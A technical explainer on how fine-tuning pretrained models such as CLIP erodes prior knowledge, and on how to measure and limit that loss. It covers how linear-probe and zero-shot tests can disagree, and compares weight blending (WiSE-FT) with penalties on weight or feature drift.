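# Fine-tuning without losing pretrained knowledge: blending weights versus penalising drift in weights or features

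## What fine-tuning changes in a pretrained model

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large, general dataset in a long and expensive first stage called pretraining. It is short, uses a much smaller dataset, and aims at one job, called the downstream task. Fine-tuning usually raises accuracy on that task but tends to damage other things the network could do. The damage is easy to miss because people usually test only the downstream task afterwards. Two kinds of remedy need none of the original data. One averages the network's weights from before and after fine-tuning, and the other adds a penalty during fine-tuning that keeps the network near its starting point.

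A network's weights are its adjustable numbers, often many millions of them, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its own weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. These intermediate results are called features, or activations, and they represent the input, such as a photograph, inside the network. The output head is a small final layer that turns the last features into one score per possible answer. During training, an algorithm computes a loss, a number that is large when the scores are wrong, and then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

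### CLIP and the satellite photographs

OpenAI's CLIP model matches images to captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million captioned images from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs. It raised the similarity between each image's vector and the vector of its own caption, and lowered the similarity between the image's vector and those of the other captions in the batch.

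In the ViT-B/32 version, the image encoder cuts a picture into 49 squares and passes them through twelve layers. Between layers, it represents each square, and one extra summary position, as a list of 768 numbers, which gives each picture 38,400 feature values per layer. Any remedy that compares features compares lists like these.

An ordinary image classifier can name only the categories it was trained on. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that announced the model, explains that adapting such a classifier to a new task requires an engineer to build a dataset, add an output head and fine-tune. CLIP can avoid these steps through zero-shot classification. To sort satellite photographs by land use, for example, the user writes one caption per category ("a satellite photo of a forest", "a satellite photo of a river"). The text encoder turns each caption into a vector, and the model predicts the category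 whose vector is closest to the image's. The caption vectors serve as the output head, and the user does not train the model on satellite photographs.

On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs in ten categories, this works rather badly. Radford and colleagues report 49.4% accuracy for ViT-B/32. They also ran a linear probe, in which they froze the image encoder and trained only a linear classifier on its features for labelled EuroSAT images. Accuracy rose to 97.0%. The features already captured most of the distinctions between categories such as forest and pasture, but matching images to captions was a poor way to use them.

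End-to-end fine-tuning changes the encoder too. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) attached a ten-way output head to CLIP's image encoder and set the head's initial weights to the caption vectors. They then trained the head and encoder together for twelve passes over 19,600 EuroSAT images, and the resulting model scored 98.76%. This is about fifty points above zero-shot accuracy, but a fair estimate of the gain from changing the encoder is about three points, because their own linear probe on the original encoder, using a different split of the images from Radford's, had already scored 95.56%.

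The amount of training involved is tiny. Counting repeats, this run showed the encoder about 235,000 images, where pretraining had shown it 12.8 billion.

### Forgetting

The loss in that run was computed only on satellite photographs and their labels. It therefore didn't penalise weight changes that improved performance on those photographs but harmed it on other tasks, such as recognising cars or handwriting. To test for such harm, Mukhoti and colleagues discarded the satellite head, froze the fine-tuned encoder, and trained a new linear probe for each of eight other tasks, and they found that accuracy fell on all eight.

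| Task | What the images show | Change in linear-probe accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs in 100 classes | −9.78 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | −8.39 |
| Stanford Cars | Models of car | −7.85 |
| DTD | Textures | −5.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs in 10 classes | −5.32 |
| SVHN | House numbers in street photographs | −5.12 |
| RESISC45 | Landscapes seen from above | −2.16 |
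| MNIST | Handwritten digits | −1.32 |

The mean is −5.72. For scale, the gain on EuroSAT was 3.2.

RESISC45 also consists of overhead images. Its linear-probe accuracy barely changed, but zero-shot accuracy on the same images fell by 28.44 points. Fine-tuning had moved the image vectors away from the captions that used to match them, while leaving the categories nearly as separable as before. The choice of measure can therefore change how much a model appears to have forgotten. Here, the loss would be severe for someone using the model through captions, but barely noticeable to someone training a new classifier on its features.

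The size of the loss also depends on the downstream task. With the same procedure, fine-tuning on SVHN lowered performance on other tasks by 11.12 points on average, while fine-tuning on Stanford Cars lowered it by only 1.56. Stanford Cars is a very narrow dataset, containing only cars, so narrowness alone can't explain the size of the loss.

The phenomenon, usually called catastrophic forgetting, is much older than CLIP. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) traces its study back to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. It is easy to produce on a small scale. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on four tasks in turn: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

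The obvious remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes some of the old data into the new training. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) ranks replay as the most effective mitigation. But Marek and colleagues describe pretraining data as "often massive, proprietary, or unavailable". OpenAI, for example, published CLIP's code and weights but not the 400 million pairs it was trained on. Language models can partly get around this by generating a substitute for their own training data, and Marek and colleagues nearly eliminated forgetting this way. Synthetic data takes work to generate and filter, though, and protects only the knowledge it covers. CLIP cannot generate its own replay data because it outputs vectors and similarity scores and cannot produce pictures.

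Missing data causes a second difficulty, which Mukhoti and colleagues stress. When a model was pretrained on 1,000 labelled categories, researchers could measure what it had lost by rerunning the original test after fine-tuning. Nobody has a list of what CLIP learned from 400 million captions, so researchers can't say exactly what a fine-tuned copy has lost and can only check the tasks they choose.

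Training only the head leaves the encoder frozen, so it forgets nothing. On EuroSAT, this would give accuracy about three points lower than end-to-end fine-tuning, which many users might accept. The gap would be far larger on SVHN, where Mukhoti and colleagues got 65.47% from a linear probe and 97.3% from end-to-end fine-tuning. When the original features are poor for the task, the encoder has to change, and the problem is then how to change it without damaging the rest of its pretrained knowledge.

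### Two different losses

Papers on fine-tuning use the word "robust" freely, and it covers two kinds of damage that are worth keeping apart.

One is lower accuracy on the downstream task under distribution shift, a change in the kind of input. A model fine-tuned to recognise lemons in photographs may do worse on sketches of lemons. The standard tests use ImageNet, which has more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and companion sets that show some of the same categories as sketches, paintings or objects in odd settings. For CLIP ViT-B/32, *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on ImageNet raised ImageNet accuracy from 63.4% to 75.9%, while average accuracy on five shifted sets fell from 48.7% to 44.2%. The change varied between sets. Accuracy fell from 69.3% to 57.0% on paintings and other renditions, but rose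 from 55.9% to 64.7% on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected by much the same procedure as the original.

The other kind of damage is lower ability on different tasks, where the categories are new as well as the style of the pictures. In the table above, training on satellite photographs made the features worse for traffic signs.

A model can lose accuracy under distribution shift without any forgetting in its features, as an experiment by Radford and colleagues shows. They froze the encoder of their best CLIP model and fitted only a linear classifier to ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but fell by 4.7 points on renditions and by 2.8 on sketches. Because the encoder was frozen, a linear probe on traffic signs, or on anything else, would have given the same result as before.

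A method that prevents one of these losses therefore may not prevent the other, and the best-known methods were designed to address different ones. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed averaging weights to preserve accuracy under distribution shift. Mukhoti and colleagues proposed penalising drift in features to preserve performance on other tasks. The headline figures in the two papers therefore measure different things. Some studies report both losses. For example, *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) fine-tunes on ImageNet and reports results for shifted versions of ImageNet in one table and for unrelated datasets in another.

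### Two families of remedy

Weight blending takes place after fine-tuning has finished. By then there are two complete sets of weights: θ0, from the original model, and θ1, from the fine-tuned model. They have the same shape, so it is possible to average them number by number:

θ = (1−α)θ0 + αθ1

Here α is the share given to the fine-tuned weights, so α = 0 gives the original model and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. If a weight was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.26 after, it becomes 0.23 at α = 0.5. The blend is a single ordinary network, no larger or slower than either model. Wortsman and colleagues gave the name WiSE-FT to ordinary fine-tuning followed by this step.

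It is a little surprising that blending the weights works, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Wortsman and colleagues note that averaging all the layers of two networks typically gives accuracy no better than that of an untrained network. The exception seems to be networks that share part of their training history, as θ0 and θ1 do because fine-tuning starts from θ0.

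Penalty methods act during fine-tuning instead. They leave the downstream data alone and add a term to the loss:

loss = task loss + λ × distance from the original model

The strength λ sets how much the distance counts. At λ = 0 this is ordinary fine-tuning, and larger values hold the model nearer to the original. (The two dials run in opposite directions: raising α moves a blend away from the original model, while raising λ keeps a model close to it.)

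Distance from the original model can be measured in weights or in features. A weight penalty, known as L2-SP, adds up the squared differences between the current weights and the original ones. A feature penalty adds up the squared differences between the two models' activations on the same image. LDIFS, the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, does this at several layers. They argue that distance between weights is an unreliable guide to behaviour, because two networks with very different weights can give nearly the same outputs.

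The feature penalty also has a drawback. It needs images to compare features on, and the pretraining images are not available. Mukhoti and colleagues use the downstream training images instead. When fine-tuning on EuroSAT, for example, they hold the features steady on satellite photographs and hope that they also stay steady on traffic signs, which can only be checked by experiment.

Changing α requires no new training, so a user can test a dozen blends from one fine-tuned model, whereas each new value of λ requires another training run.

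Any of these methods can preserve everything if the user sets it strongly enough. A blend at α = 0, for example, leaves the pretrained model unchanged, so it forgets nothing but also learns nothing. A report that a method "reduces forgetting" is therefore of little use without the downstream accuracy. A method that scores five points higher on other tasks but five points lower on the downstream task may only have been set more cautiously. One way to make a comparison fair is to hold constant how much the models have learned. In several of their experiments, Marek and colleagues train each model to the same loss on the new data before measuring how much it has forgotten. Blending weights, penalising movement of the weights and penalising movement of the features should likewise be compared by how much of the original model's ability each keeps at equal downstream accuracy.

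## Measuring what a fine-tuned model has kept

Comparing methods at equal downstream accuracy requires measuring both how well each model does the new task and how much pretrained knowledge it has kept. The new task comes with its own test set, but retained knowledge doesn't, so evaluators have to choose tests to represent it. Two reasonable tests can give very different results for the same model.

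Before any fine-tuning, it is best to choose the tests, run the original model on all of them, and save its answer to every item as well as the averages. Some of the tests should be set aside for the final report, because someone who tries twenty settings and keeps the best is selecting partly for luck.

The size of the test set also matters. DTD, the texture dataset, has 1,880 test images, so at 72% accuracy the standard error is about one point, and a one-point change is weak evidence of a real difference.

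### Accuracy under distribution shift

The simplest measure is how much fine-tuning changes accuracy on the shifted test set. But accuracy on shifted data usually rises with accuracy on ordinary data. A model that gets better at photographs tends to get somewhat better at sketches too, so a high score on sketches may only mean that the model is good in general.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced a correction called effective robustness:

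ρ = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on reference data)

The reference data are the ordinary test set, such as ImageNet's. The baseline trend β gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with a given reference accuracy. To find it, researchers plot the two accuracies against each other for many models trained only on the corresponding training set. The points fall close to a straight line if each accuracy p is converted to its logit, log(p/(1−p)). *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) notes that such a line holds across many datasets, architectures and training methods.

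Suppose the fitted line is logit(shifted) = logit(reference) − 1.5. It predicts 40% on shifted data for a model with 75% on reference data, and 56% for a model with 85%. Here is an invented model before and after fine-tuning:

| | Reference accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Baseline prediction | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75% | 60% | 40% | +20 |
| Fine-tuned model | 85% | 58% | 56% | +2 |

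After fine-tuning, the model's accuracy on shifted data fell by only two points, but its effective robustness fell by eighteen points. It is now barely better on shifted data than other models with 85% accuracy on the reference set.

That does not mean the model forgot eighteen points' worth of knowledge. If its shifted accuracy had stayed at 60%, effective robustness would still have dropped to +4, even though the model would have lost nothing. The plain before-and-after change is therefore a more direct measure of retained knowledge. Effective robustness is useful for comparing models whose reference accuracies differ, and for noticing when an expected gain is missing. When Radford and colleagues gained nine points on ImageNet by fitting a new linear classifier to CLIP, average accuracy over five shifted sets fell from 73.3% to 71.8%, according to a table that Wortsman and colleagues compiled.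 Such a gain on ImageNet normally brings a gain on the shifted sets too, so the shortfall is larger than the 1.5-point loss.

Most studies of this kind fine-tune on ImageNet, which has over a million images. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, varied the downstream dataset instead. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, uses eight shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons, renditions and digitally corrupted photographs. They fine-tune a model on one of the eight, measure the change in accuracy on the other seven, and repeat this for each dataset. The model's score is the average of all these changes. They preferred this simple before-and-after difference to effective robustness because it allows direct comparison between models with different pretraining.

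Ordinary fine-tuning of a ViT-B/16 image model pretrained on ImageNet alone raised its accuracy on the other datasets by 1.3 points. The same procedure lowered accuracy by 38.0 points for the version pretrained on OpenAI's 400 million images, and by 38.1 points for the version pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images. Surprisingly, these two models ended up less accurate than the ImageNet model, although they had started out more accurate. In a related test that used captions as the classifier, the LAION-2B model's accuracy fell from 53.5% to 16.1%.

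A model pretrained on 14 million images (ImageNet-21K) started from a fairly similar level but lost only 5.5 points, so the collapse is not simply a matter of a better model having more to lose. Hwang and colleagues also tested whether the odd styles of the downstream pictures were to blame, and found a similar collapse after fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet validation photographs. The number of downstream images made a large difference, as the LAION-2B model lost far more when they fine-tuned it on small subsets of ImageNet. The loss also grew with the amount of pretraining data, though they do not know why. For CLIP models of the ViT-B/32 design, it grew from 7.3 points with 100 million pretraining images to 23.8 with 400 million and 33.0 with two billion.

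I would not read 38 points as a constant of nature, so to speak; it belongs to one recipe.

Every model was trained for ten passes over the data at the same learning rate (the size of each weight change). A rate that suits one model may be too high for another, although Hwang and colleagues also report forgetting at a much smaller rate. Two of the eight datasets, the renditions and the sketches, share some images, which inflates the score of a model trained on one and tested on the other.

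### Accuracy on other tasks

For tasks with new categories, Mukhoti and colleagues use the linear-probe change, as in their EuroSAT experiment:

ΔLP = linear-probe accuracy of the fine-tuned encoder − linear-probe accuracy of the original encoder

Both probes use the same dataset, which must differ from the downstream one. A negative ΔLP means forgetting, and a positive one means that fine-tuning improved the features for that task. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) had used the same difference with the sign reversed, so it is worth checking the order of subtraction in each study.

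The zero-shot counterpart, ΔZS, is zero-shot accuracy after fine-tuning minus zero-shot accuracy before. Measuring it requires no further training, because the captions serve as the classifier both times.

The two measures can disagree even more widely than they did on RESISC45. Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with an ordinary classification loss and no protection against forgetting. These are the changes on eight other datasets, in points:

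| Dataset | ΔZS | ΔLP |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | −46.08 | −5.68 |
| EuroSAT | −18.06 | −0.19 |
| RESISC45 | −15.49 | −2.51 |
| MNIST | −12.21 | −0.10 |
| DTD | −9.73 | −6.06 |
| SVHN | −5.45 | +0.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | −2.39 | +1.86 |
| GTSRB | −2.16 | −0.48 |

On Stanford Cars, the model's zero-shot accuracy, measured using captions, fell by 46 points, while its linear-probe accuracy fell from 80.80% to 75.12%. Averaged over the eight datasets, zero-shot accuracy fell by 13.9 points and linear-probe accuracy by 1.6. The worst-hit dataset was Stanford Cars for zero-shot accuracy and DTD for the probe.

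A two-dimensional example shows how fine-tuning can lower zero-shot accuracy while leaving the classes just as easy to separate. Every picture of a saloon starts at (1, 0) and every picture of a van at (0, 1), and each class's caption sits at the same point as its pictures, so zero-shot accuracy is 100%. Fine-tuning then rotates all the image vectors by a quarter turn, which moves saloons to (0, 1) and vans to (−1, 0), but the captions stay where they were. Saloons now match the van caption perfectly, and vans still match it better than the saloon caption, so the model labels everything a van and accuracy drops to 50%. A new linear classifier would separate the two groups as easily as before.

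Something like this seems to have happened to the cars, whose features survived much better than their match with the text.

The match between images and captions can also improve while the features stay the same. When Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, zero-shot accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST rose by 38.35 points, but linear-probe accuracy did not change. Presumably the training moved pictures of digits closer to the captions for digits, so the gain does not seem to reflect new knowledge about handwriting.

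The disagreement also occurs outside fine-tuning. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that enlarging the text encoder during pretraining sometimes lowered zero-shot accuracy but did not lower average linear-probe accuracy over 31 datasets. A linear probe uses only the image encoder at test time, so a poor match between image and text features cannot lower its accuracy.

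### Recoverable knowledge and usable ability

Mukhoti and colleagues prefer ΔLP because it shows whether the encoder can still tell the categories apart. But a probe learns from labelled examples, so it measures what someone could recover from the model, which may be much more than the model can do without them. A user would need the 8,144 labelled training photographs to get the 75% on Stanford Cars, but with only captions they would still have the 46-point loss.

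Research on deliberate forgetting shows that a linear probe can succeed at a task the model itself can no longer do. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examines methods for making an image classifier forget one of its categories. Several of these methods reduced accuracy on that category to 0%, but a linear probe could still recognise it well from the classifier's features.

In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) measured how much ordinary forgetting is recoverable in this way. They trained small image networks on one task and then another, fitted a linear map from the new features back to the old ones, and gave the result to the classifier trained on the old features. This restored most of the lost accuracy on the first task, but not all of it for three of their four training methods. So part of the loss was misalignment, as in the rotation example, and part looks like real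 damage. The networks were far smaller than CLIP, so the proportions may not carry over.

A small drop in probe accuracy can also be a bigger loss than it looks. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, point out that a probe often does fairly well on a task before the network has ever trained on it. They therefore divide the loss by what the network had gained:

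relative forgetting = (accuracy just after learning − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after learning − accuracy before learning)

If probe accuracy is 70% before a network trains on a task, 80% just after and 71% a few tasks later, it has dropped by only nine points, but the network has lost 90% of what it learned from that task. Hess and colleagues trained a network on 19 image tasks in a row and found that its features lost nearly everything they had gained from each task except the first few, much as its outputs did.

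CLIP learned everything in one long pretraining run, so nobody can measure its accuracy "before learning" each task. The nearest equivalent is the accuracy of a probe on an untrained network of the same design. A fall from 80% to 74% on some dataset would be a tenth of what pretraining had added if that probe scored 20%, but more than half if it scored 70%.

The distinction between hidden and lost knowledge also applies to language models. In an experiment in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task dropped from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps, which seems too quick for the knowledge to have gone. The experiment tested for recovery by retraining the model on half of the old data and evaluating it on the other half. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where recall of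 old facts collapsed and then partly came back while the model was training only on new facts, before a slower and more lasting decline. A single measurement during the collapse would have made the loss look much more permanent than it was, so it is worth testing several checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training).

ΔLP is still worth keeping, although the objection is right about what it cannot show. Whether the zero-shot loss or the probe loss matters more depends on how people will use the model, and reporting both helps in choosing a repair. A large zero-shot loss with a small probe loss suggests that realigning images and text might be enough, whereas a large loss on both suggests that the features need protecting during training.

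### Comparing methods over all their strengths

A result at one value of α or λ is a fact about the method and the setting together. Suppose that two invented methods give these results:

| Method and setting | Downstream accuracy | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A, strong | 96% | −1 |
| A, weak | 98% | −5 |
| B, strong | 96% | 0 |
| B, weak | 98% | −3 |

B keeps more than A at both levels of downstream accuracy, but a study that tested A at its strong setting and B at its weak one would report that A forgets one point and B forgets three.

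The way to compare the methods is to run each over its full range of settings and plot retained knowledge against downstream accuracy. For weight blending, this means scoring the blends at α = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For a penalty, it means training and scoring a separate model for each value of λ. If one method's curve is higher everywhere, that method is better at every level of downstream accuracy. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much downstream accuracy the user requires.

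Ordinary fine-tuning needs a curve too, because a lower learning rate or fewer steps will also keep a model closer to where it started. Beating only a badly tuned baseline is therefore weak evidence for a new method. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) cites earlier work in which smaller learning rates reduced the damage to a language model's general abilities, with comparable performance on the new task.

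*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) sets a good example by varying the learning rate for ordinary fine-tuning and the main settings of each rival method, then comparing the resulting curves. Many studies do less. Mukhoti and colleagues tried seven values of λ for LDIFS, from 0.01 to 100, but chose among them by downstream validation accuracy and then plotted one point per method. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* likewise reports each baseline, including a weight penalty and WiSE-FT, at the checkpoint with the best score on the new task. Selecting on new-task performance alone disadvantages methods designed to give up a little new-task accuracy for much better retention.

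Wortsman and colleagues found that small changes in training settings could substantially change accuracy under distribution shift, and that accuracy on the downstream task didn't reveal which settings were best. Two runs can therefore score the same on the new task but differ considerably in how much pretrained knowledge they keep. Repeated runs are needed before drawing conclusions from a narrow gap between two curves.

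### What to test in a language model

A language model has no fixed list of categories, and people use it for almost anything, so the choice of tests matters even more. According to *CapTrack* (2026), most studies of forgetting cover only a small part of what users rely on, focusing on factual knowledge and largely neglecting how the model behaves in conversation.

A reasonable test set includes general knowledge questions across many subjects, reasoning problems in areas such as mathematics and logic, and instructions that a program or a person can check the model has followed. If users write in several languages, the test set should cover those languages.

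Instruction following is easy to leave out of an evaluation, but fine-tuning can badly damage it. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning cut a score on hard instruction-following requests from 50.1% to 21.3%. Before being fine-tuned for nutrition, one model acknowledged 99.6% of queries that weren't about food. Afterwards, it acknowledged 10.7%. A test made up only of factual questions could have missed these losses.

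Average scores can also hide forgetting, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) argues that learning one fact does not make up for forgetting another. It separately counts the questions that the model answered correctly before training and wrongly after it, and those that went from wrong to right. Both counts require the original model's answer to every question, so it helps to save those answers.

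Multiple-choice questions need a correction for guessing, because a lucky guess before training can become an unlucky one afterwards without any change in knowledge. With k options per question, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that flip from right to wrong by chance as

(1 − accuracy before) × (1 − accuracy after) / (k − 1)

and they subtract this from the observed share. The estimate for flips from wrong to right is the same.

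A model's accuracy on 1,000 four-option questions might fall from 80% to 78% after fine-tuning, with 70 answers going from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. Chance accounts for about 1.5% of the questions in each direction (0.20 × 0.22 / 3). Subtracting that leaves a loss of about 5.5% and a gain of about 3.5%, although average accuracy fell by only two points.

The formula assumes that the model guesses evenly among the options and that its guesses before and after training are independent. The second assumption is doubtful because the fine-tuned model started from the original one and may well favour the same wrong answers, in which case the formula subtracts too much. Random sampling of answers also causes flips, and running the unchanged original model twice is an easy way to see how many.

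A model can give a wrong answer on a test without having lost the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues describe models trained further on computer code that would answer a question about a US president and then continue into code, sometimes with more answers embedded in it, which made the real answer difficult to extract. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. Running the test with and without such examples helps distinguish a model that has lost the fact from one that has only stopped answering plainly.

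## Blending the original and fine-tuned weights

Because α can change without retraining, one fine-tuning run is enough to draw weight blending's whole curve of retained knowledge against downstream accuracy.

### The procedure

WiSE-FT, as Wortsman and colleagues apply it to CLIP, has four steps:

1. Build an output head for the original model from the caption vectors, and save the complete set of weights, head included, as θ0.
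2. Fine-tune the whole network from that starting point on the downstream data, and save the result as θ1.
3. For each of several values of α, average the two files weight by weight.
4. Score every blend on the downstream validation set and on the retention tests, and keep the one that suits the purpose.

```
theta_0 = original weights, with a head built from captions
theta_1 = fine_tune(theta_0, downstream_data)

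for alpha in 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1:
    for each weight k:
        theta[k] = (1 - alpha) * theta_0[k] + alpha * theta_1[k]
    score theta on validation data and retention tests
```

Both the original and fine-tuned weight files must include the head, because fine-tuning changes it along with everything else. The image vectors must also be processed the same way before and after fine-tuning. CLIP's caption head requires vectors of length one, so Wortsman and colleagues keep normalising them throughout fine-tuning.

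### Which α to use

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and scored blends at 21 values of α, seven of which are shown here. The mean covers five shifted test sets, including the two in the last columns.

| α | ImageNet | Mean over five shifts | ImageNet-V2 | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 68.3 | 58.1 | 61.9 | 77.6 |
| 0.2 | 76.4 | 62.5 | 68.7 | 80.1 |
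| 0.4 | 80.5 | 63.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
| 0.5 | 81.7 | 63.0 | 72.8 | 78.7 |
| 0.7 | 82.6 | 60.6 | 73.2 | 75.2 |
| 0.9 | 82.1 | 56.6 | 72.0 | 69.5 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3 | 53.8 | 70.9 | 65.6 |

At α = 0.4, the blend keeps 12.2 of the 13.0 points that fine-tuning added on ImageNet. Under distribution shift, it is 5.4 points better than the original model and 9.7 points better than the fine-tuned one. Raising α from 0.7 to 1 worsens the results in every column, including ImageNet.

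Someone who cares mainly about shifted inputs would choose an α of 0.4. If ImageNet and the mean over shifts count equally, 0.5 and 0.55 tie for best. Accuracy on ImageNet alone peaks around 0.7, but the standard error on its 50,000 test images is nearly 0.2 points, so anything from 0.6 to 0.8 is about as good. A stricter goal, losing no accuracy on any of the five shifted sets compared with the original model, requires an α of 0.55 or less, because at 0.6 accuracy on renditions drops to 77.2%, just below the original model's.

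The best α also depends on the kind of shift. It is 0.7 for ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles the training data, and between 0.2 and 0.3 for renditions, which look very different.

Users rarely have labelled examples of the shifts they will meet, so they can't always tune α for them. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing better is known. On the two CLIP models that they swept in most detail, this came within half a point of the best possible mean over shifts. It travels less well to other models:

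| Model | Original | α = 0.5 | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (336-pixel) | 76.6 / 73.3 | 86.8 / 76.9 | 86.2 / 68.6 |
| ALIGN | 76.4 / 74.6 | 86.3 / 78.4 | 88.2 / 75.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | 72.9 / 65.3 | 82.9 / 72.1 | 85.4 / 69.8 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 / 84.1 | 87.9 / 83.4 | 87.5 / 76.3 |

Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy, then the mean over the five shifts. ALIGN and BASIC-L learned from captioned images, as CLIP did, and the ViT-H/14 learned from JFT-300M, a large labelled dataset. For ALIGN and the ViT-H/14, a blend of 0.5 loses about two points of ImageNet accuracy. BASIC-L was already so good under shift that a blend of 0.5 leaves it slightly below the original model, and its best blends lie between 0.1 and 0.2. So 0.5 is a reasonable first guess, but a sweep takes only evaluation time and can improve accuracy by a couple of points.

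The best value of α also depends on the amount of downstream data. When Wortsman and colleagues tested heads trained on 1 to 50 images per class, small values of α did best with one image per class, and larger values did best as the data grew. This makes sense because a head fitted to one image per class should get less weight than one fitted to fifty.

Blending often improves accuracy on the downstream task, even though fine-tuning optimises for that task. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the larger CLIP model on seven datasets, and an equal blend of the original and fine-tuned weights was more accurate than the fine-tuned model on all of them. Accuracy rose from 81.9% to 84.6% on DTD, a texture dataset, and from 91.6% to 93.3% on Stanford Cars.

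Blending also makes the outcome less sensitive to the learning rate. Two models fine-tuned for ten passes over ImageNet, one at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the other at 3 × 10⁻⁶, differed by only 0.3 points in ImageNet accuracy but by as much as eight points in accuracy under distribution shift. The higher rate gave the lower accuracy under shift, and blending that model with the original removed the disadvantage. A user can therefore fine-tune with ordinary settings and tune α afterwards, without searching for a learning rate that preserves accuracy under shift.

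### Why averaging a non-linear network can work

A tiny network shows why averaging weights usually fails when two networks share no training history. It takes one number x and has two units. Each unit multiplies x by its own weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The network outputs the sum of the two units' results.

With weights (1, −1), an input of 3 gives 3 + 0 = 3 and an input of −3 gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the network computes the absolute value of x. A second network with weights (−1, 1) computes the same function with the roles of the two units swapped. Averaging the two networks' weights gives (0, 0), and the resulting network outputs zero for every input.

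Suppose training changes the first network slightly, to (1.2, −0.8). The average of the old and new weights is (1.1, −0.9). Each unit keeps its original role, and the averaged network behaves somewhere between the two.

A layer of a real network has hundreds of units that could swap places in this way. In two networks trained from different random starts, units in the same position will almost never have the same role, which is one reason why averaging the networks' weights fails. Fine-tuning starts from a network whose units already have roles, and it usually changes the weights too little to alter many of them.

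Blending needs linear mode connectivity, which means that accuracy stays high at every point on the straight line between two sets of weights. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned the same pretrained model twice, with different randomness, and found no drop in accuracy between the two results. Some points in between were even slightly better than either end. They explain that pretraining leaves the weights in a wide, flat basin of the loss landscape, that both runs stay inside it, and that the loss can be lower in the middle of the basin than at its edges.

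Wortsman and colleagues draw the line between different points, from the original model to the fine-tuned one. The ends then differ in accuracy, so "no drop" needs a new definition. They compare the blend with the weighted average of the two accuracies:

accuracy of the blend ≥ (1−α) × accuracy of θ0 + α × accuracy of θ1

A user could achieve the right-hand side without blending by keeping both models and, for each image, picking the fine-tuned one with probability α and the original otherwise. For ViT-B/16 at α = 0.5, this would give 74.8% on ImageNet and about 56% under shift, while the blend scores 81.7% and 63.0%. Wortsman and colleagues found that the blend was at least as accurate as random choice for every α on ImageNet and all five shifted sets.

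A shared starting point does not guarantee this. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that, on language tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, fine-tuning one pretrained model could lead to a small set of separate basins. Reordering the units did not join the basins, so the swapped roles in the toy example don't seem to explain the separation. Models in different basins also generalised differently to shifted data. The paper compared pairs of fine-tuned models, which leaves open how often a high-loss barrier lies between a fine-tuned model and the original, but its results are a good reason to check for one with each new model and task.

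### Errors that differ between the two models

A low-loss path between the original and fine-tuned weights explains why the blend doesn't perform badly, but not why it can outperform both models. The reason is easier to see when fine-tuning changes only the linear head.

The encoder then turns an image x into the same features g(x) in both models. Each model multiplies those features by its own head, W0 or W1, to get its scores. Blending the heads gives

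g(x) · [(1−α)W0 + αW1] = (1−α) g(x) · W0 + α g(x) · W1

The right-hand side is the weighted average of the two models' scores, so blending weights is the same as averaging outputs here. Averaging the outputs of several classifiers, called an output ensemble, is an old technique that works when the classifiers make different mistakes.

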